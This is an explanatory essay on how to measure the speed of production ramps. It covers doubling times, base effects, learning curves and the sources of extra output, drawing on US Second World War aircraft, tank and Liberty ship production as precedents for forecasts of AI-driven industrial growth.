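# Wartime mobilization and rapid industrialization as precedents for AI-driven production growth

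## How is the speed of a production ramp measured?

A production ramp is a sustained, rapid rise in the quantity of a good produced per month or year. The best-known ramps occurred during war and state-led industrialization: American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, Soviet heavy industry, steel and shipbuilding in postwar Japan and South Korea, and Chinese manufacturing in recent decades. Production of vaccines, artillery shells and drones has also ramped up since 2020.

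Forecasters of artificial intelligence look to these episodes because they disagree enormously about how fast physical output could grow once machines do most of the work. Most economists expect a few percentage points of growth at best, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the limits of automated production. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, against every few decades today. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a hypothetical economy in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical labour eventually doubles in days or weeks. No such economy has existed, but past ramps show how fast people expanded physical production when money was hardly an obstacle. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026)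 uses six cases, four of them from the Second World War, to estimate how robot production might respond to a demand shock, a sudden large rise in what buyers want and will pay for.

### Annual multipliers and doubling times

The annual multiplier, m, is one year's output divided by the previous year's. An m of 2 means that output doubled, and an m of 1.05 means that it grew by 5%. The doubling time, T, is the time output would take to double if it kept growing at the same rate. Since output grows by a factor of m each year, T has to satisfy m^T = 2, and taking logarithms gives

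T = ln 2 / ln m (in years, with ln 2 ≈ 0.693).

The conversion also runs backwards, as m = 2^(1/T). A product with a doubling time of six months therefore quadruples every year.

Take an invented factory that makes pumps.

| Year | Pumps made | Annual multiplier | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.00 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6,000 | 3.00 | 7.6 months |
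| 3 | 7,500 | 1.25 | 37 months |
| 4 | 11,250 | 1.50 | 21 months |

Output rose 11.25-fold in four years. The average annual multiplier is the fourth root of 11.25, about 1.83, which corresponds to a doubling time of just under 14 months. The arithmetic mean of the four multipliers, 1.94, is too high, because a factory growing at that rate would have reached about 14,100 pumps. The choice of years matters even more than the choice of average. Measured only over years 0 to 2, output doubled about every nine months, while the growth rate over years 2 to 4 gives a doubling time of more than two years.

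A claim that a shock "doubled the growth rate" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that percentage growth doubled or that the annual multiplier m did. If an industry grows by 10% a year, m is 1.1 and output doubles in a little over seven years. Doubling percentage growth to 20% raises m to 1.2 and cuts the doubling time to 3.8 years. If the multiplier doubles instead, m is 2.2 and output doubles in under eleven months. Denain and Rivière report that demand shocks sped up production growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Their figures are ratios of the multiplier after the shock to the multiplier before it, so they describe a much bigger change than the same ratios applied to percentage growth.

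### What to count

The apparent speed of an aircraft production ramp depends heavily on whether output is measured by number or by weight. Irving Holley's *Buying Aircraft*, excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *Aircraft production during WWII* (2020), points out that a heavy bomber needed up to four times as many engines and propellers as a fighter, and far more labour and material. By 1944 Germany and Japan had turned mostly to fighters while the United States was moving towards heavy bombers, so counting aircraft understates both the American lead and the American ramp. Between 1940 and 1944 the number of military aircraft built per year in the United States rose about 16-fold, a doubling time of twelve months, while output by weight rose about 45-fold, a doubling time of less than nine months.

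Weight is also an imperfect measure, because a kilogram of bomber isn't equivalent to a kilogram of trainer. Measuring output in money lets an analyst add bombers to boots, but prices change during a ramp. If a plant doubles its output while the price falls by 30%, the value of its output rises by only 40%. Statisticians deal with this by valuing every year's output at the prices of one fixed year, but the choice of year affects the measured growth. The goods whose output grows fastest are often the ones whose prices fall most, so using early prices gives them more weight and makes total growth look faster.

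The measured speed of a ramp also depends on how much of the economy is included. When a carmaker switches its plant to tanks, tank output soars, car output drops to zero, and the output of the vehicle industry as a whole may barely change. The doubling times for tanks, for all vehicles and for the entire economy are therefore very different. This matters when forecasters draw on history, because the one-year doubling in AI Frontiers covers all physical output, while most of the spectacular wartime multipliers are for single products. Comparing the two directly makes wartime growth look faster than it was.

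The measured speed of a ramp also depends on whether one counts yearly output or the accumulated stock. Denain and Rivière measure how many robots factories make in a year. *The Industrial Explosion* counts the robots in existence and puts their most recent doubling at six years. Suppose a country has 1,000 robots and its factories make 100 in one year, 200 in the next and 400 in the year after. Output doubles each year, but the stock goes from 1,000 to 1,100, then 1,300, then 1,700, growing by only 31% in the last year. The stock's growth rate would eventually catch up if output kept doubling, but it lags far behind in the early years of a ramp. Yearly output is the better measure of what the factories have achieved, while how much work robots can do is better measured by the stock.

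Annual totals can make a sudden increase in production look gradual. If a plant goes from 100 units a month to 200 on the first of July, its monthly rate doubles at once, but its totals for the years before, during and after the change are 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400, which give annual multipliers of only 1.5 and 1.33.

### The base effect

Very high growth rates appear when output starts from almost nothing. If two industries each add 10,000 units of yearly output every year, one that starts at 100 units grows by 10,000% in the first year, while one that starts at 100,000 units grows by 10%.

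| | Small start | Multiplier | Large start | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 | – | 100,000 | – |
| Year 1 | 10,100 | 101 | 110,000 | 1.10 |
| Year 2 | 20,100 | 1.99 | 120,000 | 1.09 |
| Year 3 | 30,100 | 1.50 | 130,000 | 1.08 |

In year 1 the small industry has a doubling time of less than two months and the large one more than seven years, though both add the same quantity of goods. By year 3 the small industry's annual multiplier has fallen from 101 to 1.5, though it still adds the same quantity each year.

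Denain and Rivière estimate that production of humanoid robots doubles every six months. They call this trend anomalous because it starts from tiny numbers and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing, and they put more trust in the slower trend for four-legged robots. They don't dismiss the humanoid trend, though, because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similarly early stage. This caution seems right, since a multiplier from a near-zero base is weak evidence about how the same product will grow later, and even weaker evidence about how an already large industry will grow.

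### Where the extra output comes from

An identity, true by definition, splits output into three factors:

output = installed capacity × share of time it is used × output per unit of capacity.

For the pump factory, capacity is the number of machines, and the last factor is the number of pumps a machine would make in a year if it never stopped. The rise from 1,000 pumps to 11,250 then breaks down as follows.

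| Year | Machines | Share of time in use | Pumps per machine per full year | Pumps made | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25% | 40 | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 25% | 40 | 2,000 | The firm switches its lawnmower hall to pumps |
| 2 | 200 | 75% | 40 | 6,000 | It runs three times the hours |
| 3 | 200 | 75% | 50 | 7,500 | Staff find faster methods |
| 4 | 300 | 75% | 50 | 11,250 | A new hall opens |

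Each year isolates one of the four sources of a ramp. Conversion, in year 1, means switching existing plants, workers and materials from one product to another. Longer hours raise the share of time that machines are in use. Higher productivity raises each machine's hourly output. New capacity, in year 4, means plants and equipment that did not exist before the ramp. Real ramps combine these sources. Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) records that the American aircraft industry enlarged old plants and built new ones, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that its plants ran 24 hours a day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Because the factors multiply, several modest changes in the same year can produce a large increase in output. A firm that doubles its machines, doubles its hours and gets a quarter more from each machine per hour makes five times as much.

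Conversion and longer hours each give a one-time gain. The pump firm converted its only lawnmower hall in year 1. A country has more plants to convert, but still a finite number, and the best-suited plants tend to go first. Hours have a stricter limit. One 40-hour shift uses 24% of the 168 hours in a week, so a plant that starts there can gain at most a factor of about 4.2, and less in practice because machines need maintenance. The pump factory already runs 75% of the week, so it can gain at most a factor of 1.33.

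A firm can keep adding new capacity year after year without reaching such a ceiling, as long as the machines, materials and workers for it exist. The drawback is the time to build, which is the delay between deciding on a plant and its first useful output. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, while refitting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Conversion saves little time in China, where they think a firm with unlimited money could finish a new factory in six to nine months. A Western economy is therefore likely to rely on conversion and longer hours early in a ramp and on new plants later. A high multiplier in the first two years may come mostly from conversion and longer hours, both of which run out.

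### The learning curve

Productivity can rise repeatedly, but usually in smaller and smaller steps. Engineers describe the pattern with a learning curve, the tendency of labour or cost per unit to fall by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. Let Q be the number of units made since production began, and c(Q) the labour that the Qth unit takes. Then

c(Q) = c(1) × Q^(−b),

where b is a constant for the process in question. Replacing Q with 2Q multiplies the labour by 2^(−b), however large Q already is.

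Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the relationship in 1936. He had begun studying how aircraft costs varied with quantity in 1922 (Colasuonno, 1967, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*). Wright found that each doubling of the number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by about 20%, so 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, takes about 10,700. Ten more doublings would bring the same proportional saving, but the factory would have to build more than a million aircraft.

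That example applies the 20% to each aircraft, as does Hirschmann (1964) in *Profit from the Learning Curve*. Wright applied it to the average of all aircraft built so far, a version that *Cumulative Average Formulation*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, still sets out for cost estimators. If the first aircraft took 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000 under the first version but 60,000 under Wright's, because the average of the two must be 80,000. Anyone comparing published learning rates needs to know which version each one uses.

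Learning alone cannot sustain a constant doubling time. With a fixed workforce supplying H hours a month, monthly output is H / c(Q), which grows in proportion to Q^b. Monthly output therefore rises in proportion to t^(b/(1−b)), where t is the time since production began. With Wright's figure, the exponent is about 0.47, so monthly output doubles only when t has grown 4.3-fold. If it doubles between months 6 and 26, it doubles again around month 111. Learning works better as a supplement to expansion. In a factory whose yearly and cumulative output both double every year, labour per unit falls by 20% a year and output per hour rises by 25%, so the firm needs 1.6 times as many hours each year instead of twice as many.

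The rate is not always 20%. In *Where are my damn learning curves?*, Potter gives a range of 10% to 40% per doubling for most production processes and warns that the rate is hard to know in advance. Wright also assumed no major changes to the aircraft during production. Such changes can reset the curve, as happened at a clothing firm Potter describes, where labour costs had fallen steadily over about 400,000 garments until the firm introduced a second style.

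The formula also doesn't identify a cause. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. His explanations included more skilful workers, but also better tooling and the spreading of set-up time over more aircraft, both of which a plant gets from a high rate of output even if nobody learns anything. *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina's study of a wartime bomber plant, explains why statistics can seldom separate learning from the rate of output. Cumulative output is the rate of output summed over time, so the two rise together during a ramp. A regression also cannot distinguish experience from general technical progress when production grows exponentially, because the logarithm of cumulative output then follows nearly a straight line in time. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*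 (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) therefore uses data from American war production, where output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell while experience kept accumulating.

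## How fast did United States war production grow, and how was it done?

American munitions output rose more than sevenfold between 1941 and 1944, while the real output of the whole economy rose by about a fifth. The munitions figures come from *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, the agency that directed American war industry. The Board valued every year's munitions at the unit costs of August 1943, so price changes don't distort the series. Its measure of the whole economy is gross national product (GNP), which is similar to today's gross domestic product (GDP). The fullest account of aircraft production is *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. *Procurement* (Crawford and Cook, 1952) compiles the Army's figures for tanks.

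| Year | Military aircraft | Aircraft weight (million lb) | Tanks | Munitions ($ billion) | Real GNP ($ billion, 1939 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – | about 89 |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 24.6 | 331 | – | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90.5 | 4,052 | 8.5 | 111 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 314.8 | 24,997 | 31.6 | 121 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 758.8 | 29,497 | 56.4 | 132 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101.1 | 17,565 | 61.3 | 135 |
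| 1945 | 46,001 | 580.3 | 11,968 | – | – |

The aircraft figures for 1945 run only through August, and the first tank figure covers the eighteen months from July 1939. The GNP figure for 1939 is calculated from the 52% growth between 1939 and 1944 given in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996). As with aircraft, counting tanks understates the growth in production, because light tanks fell from 64% of deliveries in 1941 to 23% in 1944.

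These are the doubling times that the yearly figures imply:

| Years | Aircraft, number | Aircraft, weight | Tanks | Munitions | Real GNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–41 | 7.2 months | 6.4 months | – | – | – |
| 1941–42 | 9.2 months | 6.7 months | 4.6 months | 6.3 months | 8 years |
| 1942–43 | 14 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 years | 14 months | 8 years |
| 1943–44 | 6 years | 22 months | falling | 8 years | 31 years |

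No series kept up its early pace for more than about two years. According to Crawford and Cook, shortages of workers, materials and plant slowed the growth of Army procurement in 1943. The slowdown in 1944 had more to do with lower military demand. Aircraft output fell after March because the services cut their requirements, and the Army had curtailed its tank programme before raising it again in June. The growth rates for 1943–44 are therefore poor evidence of how fast factory output could have kept growing.

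The rapid growth in war production also began well before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Deliveries of all goods to the War Department rose from $390 million in the third quarter of 1940 to $1.7 billion in the last quarter of 1941, doubling every seven months. Over the following year, they doubled about every six months. Entry into the war barely raised the growth rate, but it sustained rapid growth from a much larger base.

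### Why one product grew so much faster than the economy

The weight of aircraft built per year rose about 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, doubling every ten months on average. Total manufacturing output roughly tripled between 1938 and 1943, a doubling time of a little over three years. Even that rate is inflated, because 1938 was a recession year.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. Before the war, United States aircraft production was worth about 3.5% as much as car production. If an industry accounts for 1% of a sector's output and grows 64-fold while the rest of the sector stays the same size, the sector's output rises by 63%. A small industry can grow many times over by drawing workers and materials from larger industries, but those larger industries have no comparable source to draw on.

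Narrower categories of production grew faster, and more of their growth could come from resources previously used elsewhere. Between 1941 and 1944, the weight of heavy bombers built per year rose 64-fold, and the weight of all military aircraft rose 12-fold. Measured in money, aircraft output rose about ninefold, munitions sevenfold and GNP 1.2-fold.

According to the War Production Board, real output for the war rose by $44 billion between 1941 and 1944, while all other output fell by $20 billion, so nearly half of the gain was offset by losses elsewhere. Steel production grew by only 8% over those three years, so the extra tanks and ships depended heavily on steel that would otherwise have gone into civilian goods. By 1944 the military took 55% of carbon steel. Aluminium production, by contrast, had to grow because aircraft needed far more than the country made. It nearly tripled between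 1941 and 1943, which required new plants.

### From foreign orders to mass production

Before 1939, an order for fifty aircraft counted as large. Skilled mechanics gathered the parts in one place and built each aircraft there, adjusting pieces until they fitted. Orders were so few and designs changed so often that manufacturers had little reason to invest in the specialised tools used in car factories.

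The first big orders came from abroad. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed for about $25 million, roughly ten times the company's annual revenue. In 1939 France placed an $85 million order with the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, which had been close to bankruptcy. By 1940 the two governments had ordered more than 6,000 American aircraft and invested $72 million in American aircraft plants, which by one estimate brought the whole expansion forward by a year. Airframe plants, which build the body of an aircraft and fit its engines, employed 59,000 workers in January 1940 and 134,000 by December, according to *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944), a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

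On 16 May 1940, six days after Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, more than twenty times the output of 1939. Congress quickly voted the money, but a hundred days after the speech the services had ordered only 343 aircraft. Manufacturers were reluctant to sign contracts because the law capped their profits on government work at 12%, later 8%, and required a long audit before production could begin. Tax rules also made them spread the cost of a new factory over twenty years, even though orders might stop after two or three.

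Congress suspended the profit cap and cut the write-off period to five years. The services also turned to contracts that repaid a firm's costs and added a fixed fee. These contracts protected firms from losses if they underestimated their costs, which were hard to predict for mass-produced bombers. Because the fee was fixed, firms earned nothing extra by letting costs rise. Crawford and Cook found that these contracts made up 47% of the value of the Army's supply contracts of $10 million or more between June 1940 and the end of 1944.

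Even with better terms, most aircraft firms could not pay for the plants, and banks hesitated to lend for factories that might stand empty after the war. The government therefore became the main investor, largely through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of a Depression-era federal lending agency. The Corporation paid for buildings and machine tools and leased them to private firms. For example, it financed a new plant in Dallas for North American Aviation and leased the company tools for its expansion in Los Angeles. By the end of the war, the federal government owned about 90% of American aircraft manufacturing capacity. Across all industries, federal money covered 31% of spending on new facilities in 1941 and 64% in 1942.

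Manufacturers also had to subcontract work, which few wanted to do at first. According to *The Production Record*, the large aircraft companies feared that they would be training future competitors, and many potential subcontractors preferred civilian orders as long as they could get them. Many suppliers lost that option when civilian car production ended. By January 1942 some aircraft companies were subcontracting half of their work. *The Production Record* puts subcontractors' share of airframe weight over the whole war at about 30%, but Levenson put it at only a fifth.

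The two leading aircraft engine makers, Wright and Pratt & Whitney, expanded in different ways. Between July 1940 and August 1945, Wright built about 136,000 engines in its own plants and Pratt & Whitney built about 130,000. Wright preferred to open branch plants under its own management, though it also had two licensees, Studebaker and Dodge, which added 82,000 engines. Pratt & Whitney licensed its designs to Buick, Chevrolet, Ford and Nash-Kelvinator, which added 209,000. Experienced managers were among the scarcest resources in the aircraft industry, and licensing let Pratt & Whitney draw on managers from the car industry.

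Aircraft deliveries first passed a rate of 50,000 a year in August 1942, 27 months after Roosevelt's speech. By then he had raised the targets to 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943, and industry reached 80% of the first and 69% of the second. Employment in airframe plants peaked at 936,000 in November 1943, almost sixteen times its January 1940 level. The whole aircraft industry, including suppliers, grew from about 100,000 workers to 2.1 million.

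Extra workers account for only part of the growth in output. Between January 1941 and May 1944, the number of people building airframes, including subcontractors' staff, rose 6.6-fold and the weight delivered per worker each month rose 4.6-fold, which together made monthly weight rise thirtyfold. Some of the gain per worker came from longer hours in 1941. Most of the rest came as moving assembly lines and specialised tools replaced craft methods, although a shift towards heavier aircraft may also have helped.

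The industry could not have moved even this fast with new designs. *The Production Record* gives the dates when design work began on twelve major combat aircraft and when the services accepted the 500th of each. The types begun before 1939 took an average of four and a quarter years between those dates, excluding the B-17 bomber, which waited years for a large order. Later types took about three years. Work on all twelve had started by January 1941, eleven months before the United States entered the war. The production ramp of 1942–44 was therefore the last stage of a longer process, and a doubling time measured over those years leaves out the slowest part of that process.

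### Willow Run

Ford tried to skip the craft stage at the Willow Run plant in Michigan by building the B-24, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated, on a full assembly line from the start. The company broke ground in spring 1941 and finished its first complete bomber in autumn 1942. For about two years the plant delivered almost nothing, and the government considered taking it over. Several established aircraft makers with less money and no experience of mass production reached high-volume production sooner.

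Poor drawings were one cause of the delay. Ford's engineers found drawings for only about 80% of the aircraft, and many of those contradicted one another. Aircraft makers had managed with such drawings because their foremen and mechanics knew what was missing, including how precisely each part had to fit. Ford's car production methods gave each worker a small, fixed task and used tools made for one part, so the company had to write that knowledge down first. It replaced the 7,500 original drawings with more than 20,000 new ones.

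The design also kept changing, because combat revealed faults and crews wanted more armour, guns and range. A mechanic on a craft line can change a part with little trouble, but the same change on an assembly line may require new tools and a new sequence of work. Ford had given up flexibility to produce efficiently at high volume, but its customer wanted flexibility as well.

Willow Run eventually succeeded, at least in volume. At its peak in 1944, it finished about one bomber an hour. It produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes that year, more than any other American plant and over half the weight produced in all of Germany. By then, however, the Army Air Forces increasingly wanted the larger B-29. Even a well-funded firm can need a long time to get much output from new capacity, as Willow Run did.

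The Army used modification centres to handle constant design changes. Factories kept building a standard model, and crews flew the finished aircraft to the centres, where workers added new equipment or adapted the planes for the Arctic, the desert or anti-submarine patrols. Commercial airlines ran many of the early centres because they had hangars and mechanics, and the aircraft makers had no spare capacity. The first centre opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. There were twelve by July, and at their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people.

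Altering aircraft after they were built kept the assembly lines moving but took a lot of extra labour. Workers had to open up completed aircraft to reach parts that would have been easy to fit earlier, and in one case they spent 8,000 hours altering an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. By 1944, two large depots in Europe with some 28,000 men were also devoting most of their resources to alterations. Figures for aircraft accepted at the factory therefore exceed the number ready to fight, and factory labour hours per aircraft leave out some of the work.

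Production targets caused a similar distortion in the supply of spare parts. Because the White House and the services tracked the number of complete aircraft, manufacturers sometimes met their schedules by neglecting spares. By the summer of 1941 the shortage was so bad that the Air Corps used about a fifth of its new aircraft for parts.

### Conversion, new plants and idle workers

The car industry is the clearest case of conversion. Carmakers sold an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941, according to San Jose State University's *U.S. Economic Productivity 1941-1944*. After the government halted civilian production early in 1942, sales fell to about 223,000 that year and 139 in 1943. The halt freed managers, engineers, workers, floor space and a network of suppliers for war production.

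Converting car plants to war work freed fewer useful machines than one might expect. When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney engines, its plant had only about 10% of the tools it needed. Aircraft engines had to produce far more power for their weight than car engines, which required much more precise machining. Converting a car firm to aircraft work therefore often meant keeping the organisation and replacing the equipment. Several of the best-known "converted" plants were new, including Willow Run and the Detroit plant where Chrysler built tanks. The Chrysler plant built 907 Sherman tanks in December 1942, according to Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy*, and 22,234 tanks by the end of the war, a quarter of the American total.

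New capacity accounted for a very large part of the growth in production. War construction rose from $4.9 billion in 1941 to $12.7 billion in 1942, then fell to $3.0 billion in 1944 as munitions output reached its peak. The number of airframe plants rose from 21 in early 1940 to 54 at the end of 1942. *The Production Record* estimates that floor space for aircraft work grew as much as twelvefold between 1940 and 1944, and eight- or ninefold for the main contractors alone. The twelvefold figure includes subcontractors, so it mixes new buildings with converted ones. The weight of aircraft built rose about 45-fold, so output per square foot must have risen nearly fourfold, through longer hours, better methods and heavier aircraft.

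The country also had unused labour. The Depression had left 5.0 million Americans unemployed in 1941, or 9% of the labour force, even after two years of rising military orders. By 1944 the figure was 0.8 million. If all the unemployed of 1941 had found jobs and produced as much as the average civilian worker, output would have risen by about 10%. The average working week in manufacturing also rose by 18%, from 38 hours in January 1940 to 45 in August 1944. This slack was tiny compared with the 45-fold increase in the weight of aircraft produced, but large compared with the 22% growth of real GNP between 1941 and 1944. An economy that began a similar expansion at full employment would lack this reserve and would have to divert more resources from civilian production.

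Most of the reserve, however, went into the armed forces rather than factories. Between 1941 and 1944 the labour force grew by 8.3 million as women, students and others joined it, and unemployment fell by 4.2 million. The armed forces absorbed 9.8 million of these people, and civilian employment rose by only 2.7 million.

### Did the economy really grow that much?

Those labour figures are one reason the economist Robert Higgs rejects the common view of the war as a time of prosperity. He argues that unemployment vanished chiefly because the government conscripted millions of men. His deeper objection is to how GDP is measured. In peacetime, statisticians value goods at the prices buyers freely pay, but the only buyer of tanks and bombers was the government, which controlled much of the economy and spent whatever it thought victory required. The prices it paid don't measure what the output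 was worth to anyone. Price controls also make real consumption look too high, because when goods are scarce, quality falls and some trade moves to the black market, true prices rise by more than the official index used to adjust spending for inflation.

Even the official figures show little gain for households. Real consumer spending fell from $69.7 billion in 1941 to $68.3 billion in 1944, and spending on durable goods such as cars and appliances fell by more than 60%. Gropman notes that consumption rose between 1939 and 1944 in the United States, alone among the countries at war. If both accounts are right, the increase came before 1941, while the economy was still putting idle capacity to use. Any hidden inflation would mean the wartime decline was larger than the official figures show.

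GDP measures production, and a bomber is a product whether or not it improves anybody's standard of living. A government at war also has good reason to value it. These points answer Higgs's charge that munitions should hardly count, but they don't settle how to price munitions. The average cost of a B-17 fell from about $301,000 in 1939–41 to $204,000 in 1944, and a free market would not have produced either price. Valuing the 1944 aircraft at the earlier price counts it as 47% more output than valuing it at the 1944 price.

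Physical counts avoid most of this difficulty. A billion pounds of airframes in 1944 is the same quantity whatever prices are used, so counts of aircraft, tanks and aluminium are better evidence of what factories can do than wartime GDP. Higgs's argument mainly affects comparisons between a single product and the whole economy. If he is right about hidden inflation, real output was growing too slowly to double within eight years even at the height of the mobilization, and aircraft production outpaced the rest of the economy by more than the official figures suggest.

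## How did shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty ship?

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships to nearly the same design and recorded the labour that went into each. Few other production ramp-ups left such detailed records, so economists have used Liberty ships since 1945 to study why factories get faster as they expand.

The Liberty was a plain steam-powered cargo ship that carried about 10,000 tons at 11 knots. Its design came from Britain, where by early 1940 German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the yards could replace them. That autumn a British mission went to the United States to order 60 ships (Bourneuf, *Workhorse of the Fleet*, 1990). It soon learned that the country had too few building berths even for that order, so new yards had to be built first. One of the bidders was a partnership between an established shipbuilder and a group of civil engineering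 contractors headed by Henry Kaiser, who became the best-known shipbuilder of the war. In January 1941 the US government announced an Emergency Shipbuilding Program of another 200 ships, which it enlarged several times over the next eighteen months. The Maritime Commission, the federal agency for merchant shipping, placed the orders.

Much of the work went to the Pacific coast, where large-scale shipbuilding had practically disappeared before reviving in about 1938, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1944). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*, which also covers naval and repair work, puts employment in Pacific shipyards at 18,400 in January 1940 and 592,900 in July 1943, a 32-fold increase from a very small base. On the Atlantic coast, where the industry was older, employment rose only about sevenfold.

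Deliveries of merchant ships grew as follows. Deadweight is the weight a ship can carry.

| Period | Ships delivered | Deadweight (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 53 | 0.63 |
| 1941 | 95 | 1.09 |
| January–August 1942 | 367 | 4.88 |
| 1943 | 1,896 | over 19 |
| 1944 | 1,677 | over 16 |

The first three rows come from Time's *U.S. At War* and count cargo ships. The last two come from the Otago Daily Times' *American Ship Yards* (1945) and count all merchant ships, so the comparison is approximate. Yearly tonnage rose more than 17-fold between 1941 and 1943, doubling in just under six months on average. Aircraft output by weight took nearly eight months to double over the same two years. Yards delivered an average of 3.4 Liberty ships a day in 1943, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2021), which is about two thirds of that year's ships. Deadweight tonnage fell in 1944,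 but the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that the ships themselves weighed slightly more in total than those of 1943. Some yards were by then switching to the Victory ship, a heavier and more complex design.

### Moving work off the ways

A way is the berth on which workers lay a ship's keel, put the hull together and launch it. Since each way holds one hull at a time, the ways limit a yard's output:

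ships launched per year = number of ways × 365 / days each ship spends on a way.

A yard with 16 ways that keeps each ship on the way for 160 days can launch about 36 ships a year. If it cuts that time to 40 days, it can launch 146, as many as if it had built another 48 ways.

The Liberty yards shortened each ship's time on the slipway by doing much of the work elsewhere. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) describes yards laid out roughly like a conveyor belt. Steel entered on the inland side and passed through a large prefabrication area, where workers joined plates into major sections of the ship. Rail wagons or mobile cranes took the sections to the slipway, and large revolving cranes lifted them onto the hull. After the launch, the ship moved to a nearby dock for painting, joinery, wiring and rigging, and the yard typically laid another keel on the empty slipway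 within a day.

Liberty shipyards depended on welding, which replaced most of the riveting done in older yards. A Liberty had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welders supplied about a third of the direct labour. Workers welding on the ground could turn a plate to the easiest position or use an automatic machine. Kaiser ran his yards as assembly plants for parts made elsewhere and set up schools on site for unskilled recruits, according to Maritime Reporter (2014). Tassava, in *Launching a Thousand Ships*, credits the new assembly methods to federal agencies working with Kaiser and another contractor, Bechtel.

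Crane capacity limited the size of the sections a yard could assemble in advance, and so affected how much work was left to do on the slipways. A yard could raise its output by buying bigger cranes and enlarging its prefabrication area, without adding slipways.

Calship, a yard on Terminal Island in Los Angeles, is the best-documented case. Construction of the yard began in January 1941, and it delivered 336 Liberties between February 1942 and May 1944, just over 150 a year. That is close to the 146 that the formula gives for its 16 ways at 40 days each, which was the average stay across the industry in 1943. Thompson compiled these figures for Calship and three other large yards:

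| | Calship | Richmond No. 2 | Bethlehem-Fairfield | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways at peak | 16 | 12 | 16 | 11 |
| Days, first ship | 273 | 159 | 244 | 253 |
| Days, last ship | 48 | 27 | 40 | 25 |
| Days, fastest ship | 31 | 7 | 28 | 20 |
| Labour hours, first ship | 1,735,000 | 1,164,000 | 1,199,000 | 1,058,000 |
| Labour hours, last ship | 475,000 | 352,000 | 465,000 | 530,000 |
| Labour hours, lowest | 406,000 | 302,000 | 412,000 | 294,000 |

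At Calship, the number of days to build a ship fell by a factor of 5.7 and the labour hours by a factor of 3.7. The fall in days exaggerates the improvement because the count starts when workers lay the keel, so it leaves out any work that the yard moved to prefabrication before that date. Naval Gazing puts the total for a typical Liberty ship in 1943 at about 85 days, with 35 for fabrication before the keel was laid, 40 for work on the ways and 10 for fitting out. Labour hours are a better measure of efficiency, although a yard's hours exclude the work of people who made engines and parts elsewhere. Bourneuf estimates that the supporting industries needed at least another million workers.

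Richmond No. 2, one of Kaiser's yards, built the *Robert E. Peary* in seven days in November 1942. Thompson calls this a publicity stunt under exceptional circumstances, and the yard's next fastest ship took 25 days. If the yard could have matched the seven-day time on all twelve ways, it would have delivered more than 600 ships a year, but it delivered 440 in the whole war. A yard can finish one ship very quickly if it prepares the sections beforehand and gives that ship first call on workers and cranes, but the other ships then have to wait. The *Peary* is therefore almost no evidence of how fast a yard could produce Liberty ships, though it does show how fast a crew could assemble one.

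### Did experience cut the hours?

Allen Searle showed in the *Monthly Labor Review* in 1945 that labor hours per Liberty ship followed a learning curve. Each time a yard doubled its cumulative output, its hours per ship fell by between 12% and 24%, depending on the yard. Calship fits this range. Its hours fell from 1,735,000 for the first ship to 475,000 for the last, over about 8.4 doublings, which is 14% per doubling.

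Twenty years later, Leonard Rapping tried to separate the effect of experience from the effects of other changes. Across the industry, hours per ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944, so output per hour rose by 122%. Rapping gave this as about 40% a year, but the compound rate was about 30%. In American manufacturing, the rate was 5.6% a year in the 1920s, one of its best periods. Individual yards improved faster than the industry average because new, inexperienced yards kept joining and held the average down.

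Rapping took monthly data from fifteen yards and fitted the equation

y = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ.

Here y is the tonnage a yard delivered in a month, W the number of ways in operation, L the hours worked, and Y the total tonnage the yard had delivered before that month, which measures its experience. A is a constant, and the term with t allows for technical progress that would have happened over time regardless of experience. Doubling a yard's experience while keeping its ways and hours the same multiplies its monthly output by 2^γ. Rapping's estimates of γ averaged 0.23, which implies that output rose about 17% with each doubling of experience. Across six versions of the equation, this increase ranged from 11% to 34%. Once he had allowed for experience, calendar time had no significant effect.

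Economists found this persuasive because many yards had built the same ship with what looked like the same equipment. Robert Lucas wrote in 1993 that he knew of no better evidence on how productivity grows on the job.

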